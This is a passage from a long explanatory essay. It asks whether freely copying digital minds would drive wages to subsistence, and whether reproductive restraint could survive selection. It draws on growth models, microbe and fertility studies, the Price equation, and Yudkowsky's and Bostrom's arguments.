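Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put the argument into a standard model of economic growth. Later economists date the paper to 2001. Output Y depends on labour L, computers used as tools M, and all other capital K, which includes education:

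Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

A is the general level of technology. The exponents measure how much each input contributes, so if α is 0.25, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%. Hanson's one unusual step was to define labour as the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them, including both uploads and artificial intelligences.

He assumed that competition sets the wage equal to what one more worker adds to output, that investors demand a constant rate of interest, and that factories can build machines instantly. In his model, human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years.

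Investors build a machine worker only if it earns the interest on its price plus the value it loses as newer computers get cheaper. If computer prices halve every two years, a machine that costs 100 loses about 29 in its first year, so with interest at 10% it has to earn about 39. Early on, human workers cost less than this, so nobody builds machine workers. Computers serve only as tools, and wages rise with output per person. Eventually the yearly cost of a machine worker falls to the human wage. Investors then build as many as they can profitably employ, which keeps the wage equal to that cost. From then on, the wage halves every two years, as computer prices do.

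With exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for capital and 0.02 for computers, economic growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Over two years, output grows about 2.5-fold but the number of workers grows about fivefold, so output per worker halves.

A machine worker can keep itself running as easily after this halving as before, because its hardware becomes cheaper at the same rate. The income a digital mind needs for subsistence therefore falls with the price of hardware. Its wage falls sharply relative to things that don't get cheaper as quickly, such as land or human food.

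In one of Hanson's variations, people still want some services from a real human, so human wages can rise with output, and the economy doubles every 27 months rather than every 18. In another, computers take over jobs gradually, starting with those where humans have the least advantage, and the wage still rises first and falls later. Under one set of assumptions, machines go from doing a quarter of all types of job to three quarters in four years. Human wages eventually fall unless humans keep a practically unlimited advantage in some jobs.

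### Land, energy and technical progress

More recent economists agree with much of this but dispute whether human wages must fall. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every kind of work given enough computing capacity (compute), and that the supply of compute keeps growing. AGI then automates all work essential to growth, and wages settle at the cost of the compute needed to do the same work. Labour's share of total income falls towards zero because compute grows and the human workforce doesn't. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's compute could rise from about 10^21 operations per second to 10^54.

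In this model, however, total human wages do not fall. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so workers' total wages have to be at least that much. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone needs land or other scarce resources, because it would have to bid for them against the AGI economy.

Two other papers use the same link between wages and the cost of machines. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of labour and ties the wage for the kind AI can replace to AI's effective price, once firms start adopting it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that physical work may need so much more compute than mental work that humans keep doing some of it for a very long time, and keep a share of total income.

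A human who earns a wage equal to the cost of compute can spend it on food and rent, but an upload has to spend it on the compute she runs on. A wage that is comfortable for the human can therefore be only subsistence for the upload. It may even fall below subsistence. If a purpose-built AI does her job with a tenth of the compute, the wage pays for only a tenth of her hardware. Shulman and Bostrom likewise expect that wages at machine subsistence may be too low for "obsolete digital minds" as well as for humans, and that hardware owners will often erase older minds to make room for more productive ones.

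The dispute over human incomes is largely about land, energy and other inputs that investment cannot increase. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) compares robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once there are enough tools and buildings for everyone. But if the amount of land is fixed, each worker has less of it to use, and wages can fall.

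How far wages fall depends on how much production relies on natural resources, including land. These resources now account for less than 5% of income. If that share stayed at 5% and technology stood still, multiplying both workers and capital by a million would only halve the wage. Wages could fall much further if capital grew more slowly than the number of workers. If labour's exponent in the production function is 0.6, a hundredfold increase in workers with no new capital cuts the wage by 84%. Wages could also fall much further if natural resources were hard to replace with other inputs, because their share of income would then rise towards 100% as everything else became abundant.

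Differences between humans and machines can also protect human wages. In one version of Trammell and Korinek's model, where land takes 5% of income and technology improves only the machines, human wages still rise unless machines are almost perfect substitutes for people. This does little to protect an upload's wages, because she competes with her own copies, which are perfect substitutes for her. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell describes how wages could also fall without a shortage of land. If machines become very productive on their own, investors may move capital out of the tools that human workers use.

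Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is more pessimistic. He argues that new technology may raise wages for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of only 1% a year would multiply output from the same inputs by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy push wages down until they cover only the energy needs of an AGI. Land that could grow food goes to computers, and a human's wage no longer buys enough to eat. Barnett accepts the reply from some economists that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, but points out that this guarantees only that trade is worthwhile, not that the wage is enough to live on. He gives a one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100.

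| Source | Land and energy | Technical progress | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Not separate inputs, but doubling all inputs less than doubles output | Continues at fixed rates, fastest in computers | Fall as fast as computer prices |
| Shulman and Bostrom | Natural resources eventually limit growth | Hardware gets cheaper; no formal model | Fall towards machine subsistence |
| Restrepo | No binding limit in the main result | Compute grows without bound | Settle at the cost of compute; human wages do not fall overall |
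| Trammell and Korinek, version with land | Land is fixed and takes a constant share of income | Continues at a constant rate | Stagnate or fall if machines are perfect substitutes |
| Barnett | Both are fixed in the long run | Eventually slows almost to nothing | Fall below human subsistence |

So the economists disagree mainly about humans. In the models, competition drives a digital mind's wage towards the cost of running one, as long as investors can add more of them. Whether the economy's output per mind also falls depends on scarce resources. It need not fall in Restrepo's model, because output grows in step with compute, but the gain goes to whoever owns the compute.

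### Low wages and high incomes

A wage is only one kind of income. On Econlib (2011), Caplan described a conversation in which he and Hanson almost completely agreed. They expected wages to fall to subsistence for both humans and machines, but they also expected humans to consume far more than their wages would buy, because humans would own land, capital and many robots. Caplan's slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who was optimistic about population growth.

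ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* instead predicted Simon's prosperity for capital and Malthus's subsistence for labour, which it called Karl Marx's vision. This fits the models better, because humans in them receive no income just for being human. A reader of Caplan's post objected that most people own little land or capital and would be left with a wage below what a human needs. A restrained lineage that owned enough capital would also live comfortably, even though its members are software.

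In Hanson's growth model, someone who keeps a fixed share of the economy's capital sees her income from it grow about 90-fold in ten years, while her wage falls to about a thirty-second of what it was. Most people today are vulnerable to this because most of their wealth is their ability to work. In 1994 Hanson advised people to diversify, for example by selling fractions of their future wages in exchange for shares in investment funds.

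The gap between owners and workers also means that average income can be a poor guide. If a billion copies earn 10 each and a million owners receive a million each, the average is about 1,000, yet nearly every mind lives on 10. A Malthusian condition concerns the typical mind, so it can exist in an economy whose average income is high or even rising. (Whether a life at subsistence is a bad one is a separate matter.)

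Caplan thought it silly for the owners to mind being outnumbered. In another Econlib post (2016), he asked whether anyone should pity the main shareholders of General Motors for not assembling cars themselves. He also quoted Hanson's more cautious claim that biological humans could own most of the em world "for a while".

### Expansion into space

Earth has room for much more growth. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. But if energy use grew by 45% a year, as output does in Hanson's model, it would match that rate in about 19 years, and further growth would have to come from space.

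Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years a civilisation can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light years. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so if matter and energy are spread fairly evenly, the resources within reach grow at most with the cube of time. This growth is fast at first, but each doubling takes longer than the last. A sphere that has been expanding for 100 years needs another 26 to double in volume, and one that has been expanding for 1,000 years needs another 260. A population growing at a constant rate always doubles in the same time.

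The reachable volume grows at a rate of 3/t, where t is the number of years since expansion began, so after 300 years a population growing by 1% a year would be growing faster than the volume. Between years 300 and 3,000, the volume grows a thousandfold, while the population would grow about 500-billion-fold at the same rate. Resources per mind would fall to one 500-millionth of their level in year 300. With fast copying, there would be hardly any delay. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, and a population that doubled every month would multiply 280-trillion-fold in four years, before the first ship arrived.

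One reader discussing Bostrom's book suggested that everyone could stay ahead of the Malthusian limit if people spread out faster than they multiplied. This is possible only if population growth keeps slowing. To stop resources per mind from falling, a civilisation expanding at the speed of light would have to limit its annual population growth to 3% in its hundredth year, 0.3% in its thousandth and 0.0003% in its millionth.

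## What happens to reproductive restraint in living populations?

Nobody has observed a population of digital minds copying freely, so evidence for or against the argument has to come from other populations whose members reproduce at different rates. Microbes come closest to copying because a dividing cell leaves two nearly identical cells. Biologists can also watch many generations of them in a few weeks. People reproduce slowly and their children often disagree with them, but like digital minds, people can decide to have fewer descendants than they could support.

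### Microbes with shared and separate food

In one experiment, biologists grew T4, a virus that infects the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, together with its host in many small wells. They moved samples between the wells, sometimes only over short distances and sometimes across the whole network. The viruses exploited the bacteria in two ways, which the biologists called "rapacious" and "prudent". Rapacious viruses displaced prudent ones when both drew on the same bacteria, a shared resource like the pasture in Hardin's commons. Prudent viruses were more productive when they had the bacteria to themselves.

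The pattern of migration alone could decide which strategy won. Prudent viruses dominated when they could travel only to nearby wells, and rapacious viruses evolved when they could travel anywhere. A plausible explanation is that a rapacious strain soon uses up its bacterial hosts and needs new ones. If it can reach only neighbouring wells, its own relatives have often emptied them already. If it can travel farther, it keeps reaching bacteria that prudent viruses have left alive.

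But separate wells do not always favour restraint. *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* describes an experiment with a different virus and host, using 24 sets of 12 wells over about 20 virus generations. The experimenters added so many viruses that several infected each bacterium at once, so viruses competed inside the same cell even though the walls kept out viruses from other wells. A virus that kills its host quickly wins this competition, although it spreads less well to new hosts. Fast killers did best when hosts were scarce.

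Digital minds could face the same problem. A restrained lineage might own its hardware but sell its work in the same market as lineages that copy themselves freely. Those lineages can still lower its wages, even if nobody can take its hardware.

An experiment on *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium used in cheesemaking, shows that the outcome of competition depends heavily on whether competitors share resources. McCully, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared two strains in *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes*. The ordinary strain ferments sugar quickly but wastefully, gaining two molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, from each molecule of glucose. The other strain lacks a gene for this fast route. It gains three molecules of ATP per glucose but grows more slowly.

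The experimenters started with a mixture in which 80% of the cells belonged to the slow, efficient strain. When all the cells shared one supply of sugar, this strain fell to less than 0.003% of the population within two transfers to fresh medium. They also sealed single cells in tiny droplets, each with its own sugar. After the cells multiplied, the experimenters broke the droplets, mixed the cells and sealed them individually in new droplets. By the fourth transfer, the efficient strain made up 99.33% of the population.

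The droplet method was about ten years old by then. Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues (2013), in *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies*, had used it to breed more efficient strains from ordinary ones, which showed that private food can lead efficient strains to evolve as well as protect existing ones. A review by Bachmann, Bruggeman and colleagues (2016), *Public goods and metabolic strategies*, attributes the method's success to the small number of cells in each droplet. A full droplet generally holds no more than 100, so a fast, wasteful mutant is very unlikely to arise inside one and eat its neighbours' food. A restrained lineage with thousands or millions of members could not rely on small numbers for protection, and a member who started to copy freely would already be inside whatever barrier protects the lineage's resources.

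The efficient strain won in the droplets without restraining its reproduction. It turned all the sugar it could into new cells, and it won because it made more cells from the same amount. The experimenters filled the new droplets with cells drawn from the whole mixture, so a strain with more cells got more droplets. A strain that stopped dividing while it still had sugar would have lost in the droplets too. McCully and colleagues also tested a mixture of four strains that included *E. coli*, which had both the highest growth rate and the highest yield. *E. coli* dominated in both the droplets and shared medium, although only the droplets kept all four strains alive.

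For digital minds, this suggests that secure property favours lineages that get more out of their resources, whether or not they copy freely. It also lets a restrained lineage keep what it has, as long as nobody hands out new resources by headcount. A guaranteed income for every mind or a rule giving each new mind an equal piece of unclaimed space would hand out resources this way.

Fast growth can also be a disadvantage. According to Innovations Report's *Survival of the selfless*, Craig MacLean of Imperial College London and colleagues had a fast, wasteful strain of yeast compete with a slow, efficient one. The two coexisted in a well-mixed population, where the researchers had expected the fast strain to drive out the slow one. The fast yeast took in sugar more quickly than it could digest it, and the resulting buildup of toxins limited how much energy it got. Hanson's reckless lineage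 similarly makes more copies than it can profitably employ.

The yeast result is weaker evidence that restrained lineages would survive than it seems. MacLean's team suggested that the ideal organism would switch between fast and efficient growth as conditions changed. Baker's yeast already uses sugar more wastefully when sugar is plentiful, as Bachmann and colleagues note in their review. A free-copying lineage could likewise check its accounts and stop when the next copy would lose money.

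### Religious groups with large families

The closest human parallels to a free-copying lineage are religious communities that have many children and retain most of them as members. The Hutterites, who farm communally in North America, numbered 443 in 1880 and 8,542 in 1950. Their population grew by a little over 4% a year, doubling about every 16 years. Hutterite women had around ten children each in the mid-twentieth century, and few members left permanently.

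The Amish have grown from about 5,000 people around 1900 to about 400,000 today, doubling roughly every 20 years. Young Amish choose whether to be baptised into the church, and about 85% or more do so. Haredi (ultra-Orthodox Jewish) women in Israel have between six and seven children on average, and the Haredi community there has grown by about 4% a year. The share who leave is harder to measure because Haredim have no equivalent of adult baptism, and estimates vary.

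If Amish women have six children each, about two thirds of the children would have to leave before the community stopped growing. A woman with six children has about three daughters, and if 85% of them stay, she leaves 2.55 Amish daughters in the next generation. This fits a doubling every 20 years if a generation lasts about 27 years.

These groups look like the families bound by a creed that Charles Galton Darwin expected to eventually outnumber everyone else, and they have grown far faster than his argument required. But the groups are still small, and their customs can change. Hutterite families are now much smaller than they were in 1950.

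Larger religious groups show how a population can have more children and still lose share. In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022), Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues compared American women who attend religious services with those who do not. In both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than women born in the 1940s, so religious women kept their relative advantage. Yet the share of Americans who said they were religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. Larger families did not make up for the people who left their parents' religion or never took it up.

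### Whether inherited fertility will reverse population decline

In most forecasts, the average number of children per woman worldwide keeps falling, to below about 2.1, the level at which each generation replaces itself. Some researchers argue that the decline will reverse because people from large families tend to have large families themselves, and so will become more common.

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) built models of this process in *Correlations in fertility across generations*. The Royal Society's *A fertile future?* (2014) describes the simpler model. Each person inherits a preference for a larger or smaller family but can act on it only if at least one of several randomly chosen role models lives that way. At the start of the simulation, families are large, but a wish for fewer children has recently become widespread. Over 25 generations, fertility falls at first, as it has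 in reality, then rises and keeps rising. People who want small families pass their preference to few children, so the preference for larger families overtakes it.

In the second model, new ways of life keep appearing and children may disagree with their parents. Fertility again falls and then recovers, but not to its original level. Kolk and colleagues concluded that low fertility can last only if the culture keeps producing new reasons to have few children.

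*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) uses a formula from animal breeding. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition* describes the formula as central to the paper. Suppose half of all women have one child and the other half have three, so the average is two. Three quarters of the children then come from the larger families, and the average child grows up in a family with 2.5 children. If the heritability of family size is 0.3, the next generation's average moves 30% of the way from 2 to 2.5, reaching 2.15 children per family. The average rises again in the following generation.

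Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?* reports a projection by Collins and Page, who assumed that fertility has a heritability of 0.3 and that it would soon stop falling even without heritability. In their projection, world fertility starts to rise around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman by 2100, compared with 1.82 without heritability. The difference is small, but it determines whether the population grows or shrinks.

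In the simplest genetic models, the correlation in family size between one parent and a child is half the heritability, so a heritability of 0.3 would produce a correlation of 0.15. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites nineteenth-century correlations for mothers and daughters in the British upper classes that range from 0.04 to 0.21, which includes this value. The correlation may also change over time. In French data analysed in *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, the link was twice as strong for women born in the late 1920s as for women born in the 1960s, although most earlier research on other rich countries had found that it was stable or growing.

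Arenberg and colleagues accept that family size runs in families but deny that this guarantees growth. They divide women into a high-fertility type and a low-fertility type. Let F be the average number of daughters that a high-fertility woman has, and let p be the fraction of those daughters who become high-fertility women themselves. If nobody moves from the low type to the high type, the high type grows only if

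p × F > 1

High-fertility women who average 1.2 daughters each more than replace themselves. But if only 80% of those daughters also have high fertility, each woman has an average of only 0.96 high-fertility daughters, and the number of high-fertility women falls.

In their main example, daughters can switch type in either direction. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average, 80% of whom keep the type. Low-fertility women have 0.33, 25% of whom switch to the high type. At these rates, the population settles at about three quarters high-fertility women and then shrinks by about 1.3% per generation. If 82% of high-fertility women's daughters kept the type instead of 80%, the population would grow. Mothers' and daughters' fertility would be positively correlated in both cases, so we cannot infer from a positive correlation whether the population will grow or shrink.

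Arenberg and colleagues also point out that F itself is falling. Among women born between 1950 and 1989, the number of children they had by age 30 fell in 46 of the 48 mostly poorer countries studied. It also fell in all 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, education, and rural or urban residence. If F falls below one, the high-fertility type shrinks even if every daughter is the same type as her mother.

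The dispute is therefore about whether anything other than inheritance will keep pushing fertility down. In Collins and Page's model, each generation's fertility depends only on the previous generation's, so the model leaves out continuing cultural change that affects every family. Kolk and colleagues allow for such change and find that it can keep fertility low. Arenberg and colleagues think this is likely, given the record of recent decades. In a comment on Overcoming Bias, one of the Collins and Page paper's two authors agreed that it was fair to ask whether fertility would rebound above replacement, and said that the interaction between culture and inheritance needed more research.

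*Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compares several models' fifteen-year fertility forecasts for 144 populations with what happened. Two of the models underestimated both the decline in South Korea, where fertility fell below one birth per woman, and the recovery in Romania. All but one of the models predicted a decline in Kazakhstan, where a recovery had already begun. Since fifteen-year forecasts can miss in both directions, a forecast for 2100 that depends on an assumed heritability deserves little trust.

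#### Shares and totals

The demographers are arguing about the size of the population, but the first conclusion of the selection argument is about each type's share of it. *Economic dynamics with differential fertility* (2025) formalizes this distinction in a model where people reproduce asexually, as digital minds would. Multiplying everyone's fertility by the same number changes the total population but leaves each type's share what it would otherwise have been, even if the number differs in every generation. A culture that halved everyone's family size would therefore shrink the population without slowing the spread of the more fertile types.

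Falling fertility is therefore weak evidence against the claim that restrained lineages lose share. Switching between types is a more serious problem for that claim. In the example with 1.2 and 0.33 daughters, high-fertility women have more than three times as many daughters as the others, yet they never exceed about three quarters of the population, because a fifth of their daughters switch type in every generation.

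Free-copying lineages would be much less exposed to this. A lineage that doubles every month keeps growing unless more than half its members turn to restraint each month. Lineages could also guard against changes of heart by making new copies from an old saved state. But the danger grows as copying slows. Once hardware is scarce and a lineage is growing by only 2% a year, losing slightly more than 2% of its members to restraint each year would make it shrink.

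In humans, restraint has spread mainly by example. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviews several explanations for the fall in family size. One is that people imitate those with high status, who often had fewer children in order to reach their position. An admired person can influence thousands of people, far more than a parent has children, so the taste for small families can spread faster than large families multiply. Colleran found no evidence for the rival idea that having a small family eventually leads to more descendants.

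The same could happen among digital minds if free copiers admired restrained lineages and came to share their tastes. But free copiers who were not influenced would go on multiplying, and they would face less competition for work as more of the others adopted restraint.

### The spread of farming

Selection can also act on practices that whole societies adopt. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi gives the rise of farming as an example of a change that competition caused and hardly anyone would have chosen. Farming produces more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people. When growing populations fought over land, farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer.

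Early farmers paid for this with their health. They were worse nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more disease. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, because nobody made the decision for humanity. Stone Age people had no means of deciding such a thing together. (Assadi presents this only as a plausible reading of the archaeological and genetic evidence.)

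Of the cases here, farming comes closest to matching the whole argument about digital minds. The practice that supported more people took over, and typical living standards fell. Farming also shows that an outcompeted group can lose its property as well as its share of the population. Hunter-gatherers lost their land because no court would protect it.

Some hunter-gatherers survived by becoming farmers. A restrained lineage could likewise give up its restraint once its members saw that they were falling behind. Restraint would then disappear without any lineage dying out, so counting lineages would not reveal the change.

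Modern societies seem to be under less pressure of this kind. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make their economies less competitive. Technology now changes too quickly for selection to favour the societies best suited to any one stage, but it could do so if progress slows. If digital minds can double in a month, selection might act fast enough even while technology is still changing quickly.

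### Speed, inheritance and foresight

A population that doubles every month grows about 240 times as fast as the Amish. Human restraint has survived partly because it spread through conversation, books and television faster than large families could outbreed it. A person needs almost two decades to raise a child but can change a friend's mind in an evening. Digital minds might persuade each other faster than people do, especially if they run at high speed, but making a copy could take less time than the conversation, so persuasion would lose most of its speed advantage over reproduction.

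Copying a digital mind would also pass on its values much more exactly than upbringing does. In the French and British figures, parents pass on family size only weakly, and leaving rates show that children often reject even a strict creed. Microbes inherit their growth rates almost as faithfully as copies would inherit their values, which is why the bacteria in the shared medium changed so completely in only two transfers.

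Each rapacious virus reduces the number of viruses that its well can produce, but microbes cannot foresee this or negotiate limits. Digital minds, by contrast, could predict that free copying would lower their wages. They could then negotiate limits, for example by offering payment to lineages that agree to stop at a certain number.

Such a payment would be hard to get right, because every lineage that accepted it would leave wages higher for those that had not, and the next lineage could then demand more or start copying. The hunter-gatherers could also foresee consequences and bargain, but they had no way to reach an agreement with every farming village on a continent, let alone hold the villagers' grandchildren to it. Digital minds could talk to each other easily, but they would still need an agreement that bound copies nobody had made yet.

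## Could exact copying remove what selection works on?

An agreement to limit copying would be easier to keep if every copy had exactly the same values as its original, because a lineage that chose restraint would stay restrained. Exact copying also suggests a more general reply to the selection argument. Selection needs inherited differences, and in living things new ones come from errors in copying genes. A computer can copy a file without errors, and if every copy is identical to its original, selection seems to have no differences to act on.

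### The Price equation

George Price, working in London around 1970, found an equation that makes it possible to test this reply. It divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) / mean fitness + transmission term

A mind's fitness here is the number of minds it leaves after one period, counting itself if it is still running. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when minds with more of the trait also leave more minds. The transmission term is the average difference between a mind's trait and the trait of the minds it leaves, with fitter minds counting for more. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the equation in two steps. He weights each type by its fitness, which gives the average trait if offspring exactly resemble their parents, and then adds any change between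 parents and offspring.

Suppose a population consists of 10 free copiers and 90 restrained minds. The trait is 1 for a free copier and 0 for a restrained mind, so its average is the free copiers' share. In one period each free copier makes one copy and the others make none. There are now 20 free copiers among 110 minds, so their share has risen from 10% to 18.2%. The equation gives the same increase of 8.2 percentage points. Mean fitness is 1.1. The covariance is the average of fitness times trait (0.2) minus the product of the two averages (1.1 × 0.1), or 0.09, and 0.09 divided by 1.1 is 0.082.

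With two types, the covariance equals the fitness gap times p × (1 − p), where p is the free copiers' share. It is zero when p is 0 or 1, because everyone is then the same type.

| Free copiers at the start | What happens in copying | Selection term | Transmission term | Free copiers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone keeps their type | +8.2 points | 0 | 18.2% |
| 10% | A quarter of the 20 free copiers turn to restraint | +8.2 points | −4.5 points | 13.6% |
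| None | Everyone keeps their type | 0 | 0 | None |
| None | 1% of minds turn to free copying | 0 | +1 point | 1% |

Exact copying makes the transmission term zero but leaves the selection term unchanged. *The Price equation program* (2018) covers this two-type case and finds that when individuals keep their type, the covariance accounts for the whole change. So the reply works for a population in which everyone is already alike, as in the table's third row, and within a single lineage of identical copies. It does not work between two lineages that differed from the start, because exact copying preserves their differences.

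The transmission term weights each mind by its fitness, so changes in minds that leave no descendants don't affect it. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives the example of very sick individuals who would pass on a distorted trait if they reproduced, but never do. Similarly, when copies are made from an old saved state, a mind that has a change of heart after that state was saved leaves no descendants, so the lineage doesn't inherit the change.

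### Yudkowsky on corporations and nanodevices

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, used the Price equation to argue that competition alone isn't enough for evolution to continue. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky 2007) quoted Perry Metzger's claim that selection pressure exists whenever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics, and argued that this pressure is often very weak.

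Companies compete, go bankrupt and sometimes spin off new companies, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely. Much of a company's character comes from its leaders, and a chief executive can't be copied. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can build on no more than about four generations of success. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a gene that gives a 3% advantage can spread over 768 generations, and another gene can then build on it. Bankruptcy removes incompetent companies, but Yudkowsky compared this to short-lived stars disappearing from the night sky, which doesn't make future stars burn longer.

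Self-copying machines built from individual atoms could copy their instructions almost perfectly, and would then hardly vary. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had proposed encrypting the instructions. Yudkowsky wanted an encryption in which changing one bit scrambles the whole plan, so that a random error produces a broken device rather than a slightly different one. Faults outside the instructions could still spread. A robot arm missing one carbon atom might build other arms missing the same atom. But Yudkowsky expected such a fault to barely change the speed of copying, perhaps to 999.99999 seconds per copy where other devices take 1,000. The devices would also run out of matter after a few generations, leaving few births and deaths for selection to act on.

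The limit that Yudkowsky found in companies would not apply to uploads, because an upload who runs a company can split in two, and both copies will have her character. Minds also vary much more than encrypted machines do. The faulty robot arm changes the rate of copying by one part in a hundred million, while a difference between two people's attitudes to being copied could easily change it severalfold.

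The conditions Yudkowsky listed in the essay are also for producing complex adaptations, which takes many rounds of small improvements. Free copiers don't need any new adaptation to outgrow restrained lineages, so they wouldn't need many generations. One commenter on the essay made this point with robots that copy themselves until a separate circuit shuts them off. If an error leaves one robot's offspring without a working circuit, they can multiply exponentially after a single step of selection. The commenter added that selection could similarly ensure that one type of space colonist eventually dominates the frontier, even if it starts out very rare.

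Another commenter doubted that designers would keep the encryption, because a device that must constantly decrypt its own instructions and can't adapt to new threats is at a disadvantage against one without these burdens.

### Where new variants come from

Bostrom agreed that an advanced society could stop random mutation. Error-correcting codes can make copying errors negligible, and technicians could check several times that an upload's copy is identical to the original before running it. A simple code stores each bit several times and takes the majority value. Suppose a mind takes up 10^15 bits and each stored bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Without a code, the copy contains about a billion errors. Storing each bit three times reduces this to about 3,000, and storing it five times reduces it to about one error per hundred copies.

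But a mind changes once it starts running. Bostrom pointed out that ordinary growth could turn someone into a single-minded competitor even if nothing in her initial character suggested it. She might also come across an ideology that has this effect. Enhancing her memory or giving her a new capacity could change her motives in ways nobody predicted.

Uploads might also exchange parts. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, an upload stops doing her own arithmetic and buys time on a specialised module. She then rents a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that reads her goals and manages her affairs. Combining modules from different minds could produce behaviour that none of those minds showed. Copying with error correction would preserve this new behaviour as faithfully as it would the old.

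Bostrom thought a society might have to ban enhancement and individual experimentation, and never reorganise itself, to prevent all such changes. He called such a world "fossilized" and thought it undesirable in itself. A less drastic ban would let some variants through, and a few might be enough, since free copiers can spread from very small numbers.

Even a frozen society would fail if some of its founders already wanted to copy freely, and Bostrom thought some people alive today would want to. These people would have to disappear from the population, and he saw no practical and ethical way for that to happen. He concluded that preventing variants could play at most a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

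Exact copying is a more promising way to remove variation among AIs than among uploads. Uploads come from people who already differ, whereas a developer could start a million AIs from one trained model. But new lineages can start as long as anyone can scan another brain or train another model, so keeping out minds that copy themselves freely would require permanent control over both technologies.

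### Sorting and continuing change

"Evolution" can mean two processes here. Sorting changes the shares of existing lineages whose traits stay the same. Continuing change produces new traits within lineages, which sorting can then act on.

Sorting eliminates the fitness differences it depends on. Harris shows that without mutation, a population's mean fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. In the example above, the variance is 0.09, so mean fitness rises from 1.1 to about 1.18. It stops rising when only the fittest of the founding types remain, because the variance is then zero. Sorting therefore can't produce a kind of mind that nobody uploaded or built.

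The difference also affects how quickly a population can adapt. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model two lineages after a change in their environment. One already behaves in the way that now gives the fastest growth, and the other still behaves in the way that used to. If behaviour is fixed, the population adapts only as the well-adapted lineage spreads, and it never adapts if that lineage doesn't exist.

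Learning removes this delay. In a second version of the model, the poorly adapted lineage closes a fixed fraction of the gap each generation and passes on its progress. If the fraction is 20%, about a tenth of the gap remains after ten generations, even if nobody behaved in the best way at first. In a third version, the lineage also tries several variants of itself each generation and keeps the best, which speeds up adaptation further.

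So learning could introduce free copying into a population that began without any. In the model, however, lineages learn to do whatever makes them grow. A restrained lineage might instead judge every change by whether it preserves restraint. Lo and Zhao consider a similar case, in which agents judge their variants against the wrong target. The more variants they try, the sooner they reach that target. Selection can eventually correct the population's behaviour, though perhaps slowly. A restrained lineage wouldn't think its target was wrong, but it would face the same selection pressure.

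*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes that when sorting is slow, early behaviour may be very different from what selection eventually sustains. If restraint is still common soon after copying begins, that would therefore be weak evidence that it will last.

Harris also models AIs that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each successor gets. A successor may have little in common with its designer, and mean fitness can fall towards zero because a successful program might design unsuccessful ones. But if fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least a minimum chance of starting a line of "locked" copies like itself, mean fitness approaches the highest level any reachable design can attain. Exact copying helps selection here because it preserves what made a design successful.

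Mutation can have the opposite effect in living populations. A very fit type can lose to a less fit one if nearly all of the fitter type's mutants do badly while the other type's mutants do almost as well as their parents. Harris mentions that virus experiments have confirmed this. Free-copying lineages that copied themselves inaccurately might have a similar weakness, which more accurate copying would remove.

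### Technical means of keeping values fixed

Digital minds might prevent not only copying errors but also much of the change that comes from learning. Assadi notes that human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Even writing, our best way of telling later generations what we value, always loses some information. An advanced AI need not age or die. It could keep duplicates of itself, use error correction and respond intelligently to threats to its hardware. If its goals drifted anyway, someone might be able to reset it to an earlier state. Assadi suggests that a civilisation could prevent its values from changing if such AIs made its most important decisions and enforced its laws.

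A reset erases what a mind has learned along with any change in its values. A contract lawyer restored from a ten-year-old backup would have her old values but know nothing about the last ten years of law. Bostrom suggested "safety pacts" that might avoid this. Before changing herself, an upload gives agents she trusts the power to reverse the change if they think she wouldn't have approved of it beforehand. She could also copy herself before the change and let the copy oversee it and undo it within a set period. The lineage would have to pay for the overseer's hardware, and the overseer would have to understand a mind that might by then be more capable than its own.

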